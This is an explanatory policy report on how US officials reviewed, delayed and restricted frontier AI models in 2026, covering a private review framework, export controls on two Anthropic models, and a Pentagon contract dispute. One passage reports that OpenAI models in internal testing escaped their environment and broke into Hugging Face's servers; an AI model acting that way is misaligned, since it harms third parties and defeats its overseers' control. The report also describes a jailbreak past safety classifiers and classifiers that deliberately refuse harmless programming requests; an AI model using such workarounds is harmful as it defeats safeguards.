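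Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders, but it matters more when officials are handling a company's most valuable product. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or refused to accept a hospital as a trusted partner, the developer couldn't sue for breach of the order and would need to show that they had broken some other law.

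### The unpublished August framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that the framework had met its deadline. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement.

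The White House decided to share details of its AI framework only with companies taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even those companies have no copy of the final document, which officials did not let them scan or photograph. An Axios *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September describes them as essentially relying on memory. Nearly everything the public knows about the framework therefore comes from anonymous people recalling a meeting, although their accounts mostly agree.

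Axios' first *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's contents, published on the day of the meeting, reports that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. "Closed-source" here means that the developer sells access to the model but keeps its weights (the numbers it learned in training) private. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

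This definition doesn't quite match the order, whose only criterion is the NSA's cyber test. "National security risks" might also include help with biological weapons, which would widen the review considerably. The phrase might equally be a loose summary of the cyber test, since the person who reported it wasn't allowed to photograph the page.

The framework exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, that officials told companies they might include these models later. The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and that is a good reason to test it before release.

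Axios also reports that the models would be kept in high-security environments during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this limit would come closer to controlling development than anything else in the framework, because companies use their unreleased models for their own work. But the order lists protection against "insider-risk" among the conditions on the government's access, so the limits may instead apply to government employees who could leak or steal a model. The reporting doesn't make clear which employees are meant.

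Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This limits officials' influence over development, since they see a model only when its training is largely over. They may also miss accidents that happen earlier. In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A review that starts shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an incident. According to the September Axios report, the framework also contains no process for companies to report these incidents publicly.

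Officials from several offices will conduct the review, and no single agency is in charge. The order is clear about the NSA director's role in designating models, but in September companies were still asking whom to contact and who would have access to their models.

Outsiders have had little success in getting the text of the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. Two weeks later it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost all of them were blacked out, but saw signs that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October,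 when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It doesn't appear to have been published since.

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also carrying out the accord that Trump signed with six companies in September. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. In December the task force told developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

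### What smaller and open-weight developers complain about

Companies that weren't invited to the August meetings don't know what the framework contains. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. However, Nvidia, which Mitchell describes as a top American developer of open-weight models, did attend.

Smaller developers told Nolan they fear that a review covering only closed models will steer customers towards products that look "government-approved". So far this is mostly a prediction. Some companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model. The exemption also benefits these developers as they try to catch up with the leaders, because they can release a model without waiting up to 30 days.

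The framework only partly fits George Stigler's prediction that large companies will seek rules that keep rivals out. It does not cover the open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers closest to the American frontier. A scheme built to protect American incumbents would presumably have covered those models.

The choice of trusted partners may matter more. A bank that gets a model a month early can repair its systems before its competitors do, and a security firm can build a product around the model. Just Security notes that the large law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" and position themselves for selection. Larger companies can more easily afford to do that. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) adds that independent and open-source programmers seem to have no way of becoming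 trusted partners, although their software also has flaws to fix.

Groups that rarely agree have jointly objected to the secrecy. The progressive Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity were among the signatories of the 9 September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours stronger AI rules. The signatories warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture".

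### The design against the five accountability tests

| Test | What the design provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a statute? | The order cites the president's general authority and no particular statute | Fails if participation is compulsory in practice |
| Are the criteria public? | The benchmark is classified, the framework is private and "trusted partner" has no definition | Fails |
| Do officials give reasons? | They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate" | Mostly fails |
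| Can the developer appeal? | The order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights | Fails |
| Is the decision-maker independent? | The NSA helps to set the threshold, and its director applies it | Fails |

The statute test is the least clear-cut. A president doesn't need an act of Congress to invite companies to share their models. Protect Democracy objects that the government has named no legal basis for the framework, but that is a serious defect only if companies can't really refuse.

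The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has a stake in the outcome. A model that finds unknown flaws would be useful for its spying, and designating a model brings it into the scheme for early government access. An outsider would have no way to tell whether the agency was designating models honestly, though having a stake doesn't mean it would act dishonestly.

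### Is the secrecy justified?

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmark, because publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework, which the White House admits is unclassified. Protect Democracy is suing for the procedure, the terms, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works."

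Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise modeled on export controls for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. The government could publish a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and keep the detailed tests secret. Biden's order had a computing threshold, although training compute is a crude guide to how well a model can hack.

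Agencies regularly publish draft rules and revise them, so the fact that the framework is still changing is a poor reason to withhold it. Secrecy also hurts companies that want to comply. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the George W. Bush administration, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would put a model "in the penalty box". Officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

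The other main defence is that participation is voluntary, so a company that dislikes the terms can, in theory, decline them and release its model. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that voluntary agreements at least let people measure progress and risk in a fast-moving field.

A company may not feel free to skip the voluntary review. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly pressed Meta to sign up in June. A person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). McDermott warns its clients that the voluntary process could become a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect. A company that skipped the review might then look negligent if its model later caused harm.

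Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". By December, people who want much stricter regulation shared this view. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the newsletter Transformer described a Senate bill that would require government approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. That is a judgement about how officials behave, because the order doesn't give them the power to require approval.

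## What have US officials stopped, delayed or restricted?

Between April and December 2026, officials in the Trump administration repeatedly tried to limit who could use frontier models. Journalists reported in December that officials had also tried to limit research. The only publicly known formal order came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. In the other cases officials made requests, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

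### The spring request to limit Mythos

In late April, Anthropic wanted to offer Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. An anonymous administration official said the White House had told the company it disagreed with the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons.

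An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about "bringing additional parties in". Anthropic was evidently discussing its customer list with officials before adding to it, though the spokesperson did not confirm that anyone had told the company to stop.

Officials don't appear to have cited any legal power, and their objection didn't last. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than twice the number the White House had opposed. The objection seems to have delayed the expansion by about five weeks but not reduced its size.

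*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. It also summarises a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other outlets named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

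The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched its next model. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, officials were already approving an AI company's customers one by one, though no law required the company to seek their approval.

### Four days from launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block the model's answer if a request looks like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company warned at the launch that probably no developer could prevent every "jailbreak", a way of wording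 requests so that they get past the safeguards.

Officials knew the launch was coming. Anthropic says that the US government, British testers and private groups had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company claimed that the government had approved the release.

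Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak in Fable and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's unnamed sources. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. Axios' sources say at least five other companies called senior officials.

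The two sides give different accounts of the next day, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and described the problem only as a "national security threat". An official also told Fox Business that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat and that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

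People who weren't on those calls can't settle which version is right. In both versions, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and the legal order came only after it had not done so.

### What the Commerce Department ordered

The letter to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

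Under the rules on "deemed exports", letting a foreign colleague in San Francisco use a model could count as exporting it. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get hold of an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the law firm found this use of the powers so unusual:

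- The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's weights.
- Fable's users never received a copy of the model. They sent it requests over the internet and got answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department's export control bureau had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export.
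- The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allies such as Canada.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown infers that legislators think the bureau doesn't already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers what may be the department's best reply, that access might be a slow way of exporting the technology. In "distillation", a foreign lab can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this reply unconvincing, because the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished version of a computer program even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

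Lawyers disagree about how strong the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but found the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Lutnick warned that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but he did not say what Fable could do for a foreign spy service or who was trying to obtain it. This probably explains why Bloomberg reported that he had given no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters, which saw the same letter, reported that he had noted a risk.

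Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau can send an is-informed letter without their approval.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much the jailbreak had unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If so, anyone with a Fable account could have used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public.

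Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to find several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

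The company says it had deliberately made Fable refuse many harmless requests, so that a minor jailbreak would only unlock work that was probably safe anyway. It says the Amazon technique unlocked only requests within this safety margin. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

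Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but its claims about the other models are specific enough for rivals to check. They show that the reported examples gave attackers nothing new. Someone could still have pushed the same technique further, though, and an official who had heard about the problem the day before couldn't easily have ruled that out. This makes a short pause easier to defend than a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

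According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If true, this would badly weaken the case for the shutdown, because CAISI is the body Kessler named when a member of Congress asked who assesses such risks. However, this is Anthropic's paraphrase, published the day it won permission to sell its models again.

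The jailbreak may have prompted the order without being the only or main reason for it. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but he told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and reflected the government's own evaluation of the risk. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access. This fits the Post's report that the NSA had wanted controls before Fable came out.

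### How the controls ended

The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable stayed offline. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

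On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes from the letter and lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and report them
- work with the government on how to release current and future models
- disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

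The department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Customers could use Fable again from 1 July.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique had given attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so the fix probably made little difference to security.

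Anthropic's other promises may matter more. It offered the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help the testers and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier work, and Anthropic presented it as voluntary. But it made the offer on the day the controls ended, and Lutnick cited its cooperation on future releases as one of his reasons for ending them. An order about two finished models therefore gave officials a say in how the company releases later ones.

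### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it showed officials what the model could do and then limited the release "at their request". Sam Altman called the change "Bad news" when he announced it. This is the best-documented of the informal requests because OpenAI described it publicly.

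OpenAI cited no law for the request and did not explain what had worried officials. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while the government worked out a repeatable process for later models, according to Mayer Brown. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

It isn't clear how much control officials had over the list of partners. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* calls the partners "approved customers", but OpenAI's statement mentions only telling the government who they were. A company gives up much less control by sharing such a list than by letting officials reject names on it.

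Officials made this request within two weeks of shutting down Fable, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. That's a reasonable inference, but OpenAI might have agreed even without the shutdown. A 12-day delay does less harm to the company than a quarrel with the White House, and it may have shared some of the officials' concerns about hacking.

### The cryptography request and the reported secret reviews

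One reported request concerned research rather than finished models. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, who said the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

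*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published in Axios on 6 December, gave a similar account. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics needed to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies did.

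In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. Restricting access partly meets the reported request to keep the work within a small team, although a careful company might have done it without being asked.

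Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA had disputed the reports. An on-the-record denial normally counts for more than anonymous claims, but an intelligence agency has reasons to keep such a request quiet. The reports and the denial could both be accurate, since VandeHei attributes the request to "the Trump administration" and not specifically to the NSA.

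If officials did make the request, it went further than any of the others. In June they had decided who could use models that Anthropic had already built, but this time they would have been asking companies to stop researching a subject, which is much closer to controlling development. The security case is also unusually strong, because a method for breaking widely used encryption would be dangerous as soon as someone stole it, even if no product had been released.

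VandeHei also claimed more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's caution. He named no model, company or date, and did not identify his sources.

That makes the claim hard to assess. "Pulled back" could refer only to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, in which case only the rejections would be new. "Rejected" might mean that officials stopped a release altogether, or that they sent a model back for better safeguards and cleared it a week later.

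### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The center considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because the Fable order showed other developers what might happen if they refused.

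In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, calling the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He dislikes the idea of an agency approving AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, but thinks the present arrangement might be worse. The FDA has an established process and must decide on technical grounds, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

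The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review, while Cato wants a narrower law aimed only at significant risks. Both think tanks make the same complaint, which suggests that it isn't just partisan. But this doesn't make the evidence twice as strong, because both rely mainly on what happened to Fable and GPT-5.6.

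A licence is permission that a company must get before it acts, and not all of these cases fit that description.

| Case | Legal power cited | Did the company wait for officials? | How long it lasted | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos | None known | Probably | About five weeks | Unnamed official; Anthropic confirmed talks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Not to keep them online, but it had to before restoring them | 18 days | Good: official letters and company statements |
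| GPT-5.6 | None known | Yes | 12 days | Good on the request, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Cryptography research | None known | Unclear | Unknown | Unnamed sources; NSA pushed back |
| Other unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One report that identifies no source or model |

GPT-5.6 fits best, since OpenAI showed officials the model, held it back when they asked and launched it widely after they agreed. Londoño warns that companies which don't submit to the government's tests will probably face retaliation, but officials shut down Fable even though Anthropic says it had submitted the model for testing. A company with a licence can usually rely on it until it breaks a condition. Anthropic had no such protection, which supports Londoño's view that the arrangement is less predictable than formal licensing. For the 18 days after the shutdown, Anthropic was under a real licensing requirement,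 backed by criminal penalties.

The executive order's disclaimer is weak evidence against the charge, because Lutnick used a different law and the critics are describing what officials do, not what the order authorises.

A better defence is that the measures ended after 18 days, because officials who wanted lasting control over Anthropic's products would hardly have given it up so soon. Still, 18 days is more than a third of the usual gap between a leading lab's frontier releases, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

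The measures were also narrow. An administration official told Axios in June that only models at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government. Anthropic kept selling Claude Opus 4.8 throughout the dispute and launched Claude Sonnet 5 as the controls were ending. But the dividing line was not very clear. Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities, yet officials left it on the market.

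Many of the critics accept that there was a security problem. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, thinks Fable showed that the voluntary scheme was actually mandatory, but he also thinks the capabilities are "a real problem" that requires regulation. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), he mostly criticises the administration for being reactive and chaotic.

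The shutdown also harmed security, because the same models help defenders find and repair flaws. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that if national defence was the goal, the government had "scored an own goal". During the 18-day shutdown, hospitals and power companies lost access to a better model than the ones attackers could still use, which had reproduced the Amazon results.

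"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how officials treated the models most capable of hacking from June onwards, but it is an exaggeration for frontier AI as a whole. There is still little evidence that it extends to training or research. A developer could disprove the claim about hacking-capable models by releasing one after officials had asked it to wait, and suffering no consequences. Anthropic came closest when it kept Fable online for a few hours after the demand on 12 June. A month later, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

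## What can officials do to a company that refuses?

The "tools" that Kessler described to Congress were export controls. Officials can also label a company a supply chain risk, order it to fill government contracts under the Defense Production Act, or write conditions into contracts it wants. Congress did not design any of these powers for controlling when a company may release an AI model, but each can make refusing a "voluntary" request expensive.

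| Power | Who can use it | What officials must find | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Commerce Department | A national security ground, such as likely use by foreign military intelligence | Mainly whether the department broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers |
| Supply chain designation, 2010 law | Defense Secretary | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and milder measures won't do | Most claims, unless the department limits disclosure |
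| Supply chain designation, 2018 act | Head of an executive agency | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, and milder measures won't do | Most claims, but only in one court and within 60 days |
| Defense Production Act order | The president, who has delegated the power to several departments | The order is "necessary or appropriate" for national defence | Most claims, though judges tend to defer |
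| Contract condition | Any agency that buys AI | Usually nothing special | Breach of contract, unfair bidding, punishment for speech |

### How each power works

The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies. A company that receives an is-informed letter therefore can't bring the usual claim that officials ignored the evidence or gave no good reason. It can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond its statute. For example, it could argue that the statute doesn't cover using a model over the internet because that isn't an export, but judges usually want to see a clear violation. The department's rules allow appeals against many decisions, but these go to the under secretary who runs the export control bureau. Ignoring the letter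 to test it in court is hardly an option, since a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

Congress passed the older supply chain law in 2010 because it worried about hackers and foreign spies tampering with military computers. To use it, the Defense Secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. If the department limits disclosure of its decision, the law bars federal courts from reviewing actions "under such authority". Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that this bar may protect only the decision to withhold information, not the designation itself.

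The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Justice Department has argued that this court can't pause a designation while it considers the case, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. If that is right, a company could lose its customers long before it wins its case.

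The Defense Production Act lets the government require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers, which makes it better suited to obtaining a model than to keeping one off the market. It is less clear that officials could use it to remove a company's terms of use. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. An AI company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government could reply that the company had already changed the policy for some customers.

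Contract conditions require the least legal process. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company can refuse and lose the sale, as in ordinary bargaining, but a buyer as large as the Pentagon can influence a whole industry this way without issuing a rule.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

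Anthropic had been supplying the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, since 2024. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told Mounk that the original contract for classified work restricted mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The Trump administration expanded the deal in July 2025 with basically the same restrictions, he said. That autumn Emil Michael, an under secretary, decided that the restrictions were too onerous.

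The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It believed that Claude, its AI model, was not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a human. It also argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Ball explains that the government can legally buy and analyse commercial data about Americans, and that the main limit on doing this to everyone has been the cost of analysts. "All lawful uses" would include that kind of analysis.

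These were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

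Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even for work unrelated to the military. Anthropic received formal letters under both supply chain laws on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

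More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was also its negotiator. He argued that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" over the military and might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". At a May hearing, the government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

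Anthropic replied that the laws were about saboteurs, and that it had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It accused officials of punishing it for speaking out. It also said it couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it. The government offered no evidence against this and later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

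### Why two courts disagreed

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocks the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
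| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

In her August order, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and punished it without first giving it a hearing. She also found that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Officials had also skipped required steps. Michael wrote the risk assessment that the department's regulations required from the under secretary for intelligence, and Hegseth's six letters to Congress didn't discuss any less intrusive measure. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. Lin rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

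The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth had not violated the 2018 act or the Constitution.

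Much of the September ruling depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute. The majority read it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something for any reason, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

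The different wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement. The 2010 law requires an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company that disagrees about a contract, while the 2018 act covers "any person". But the wording can't explain why the courts also disagreed about whether officials had violated the Constitution.

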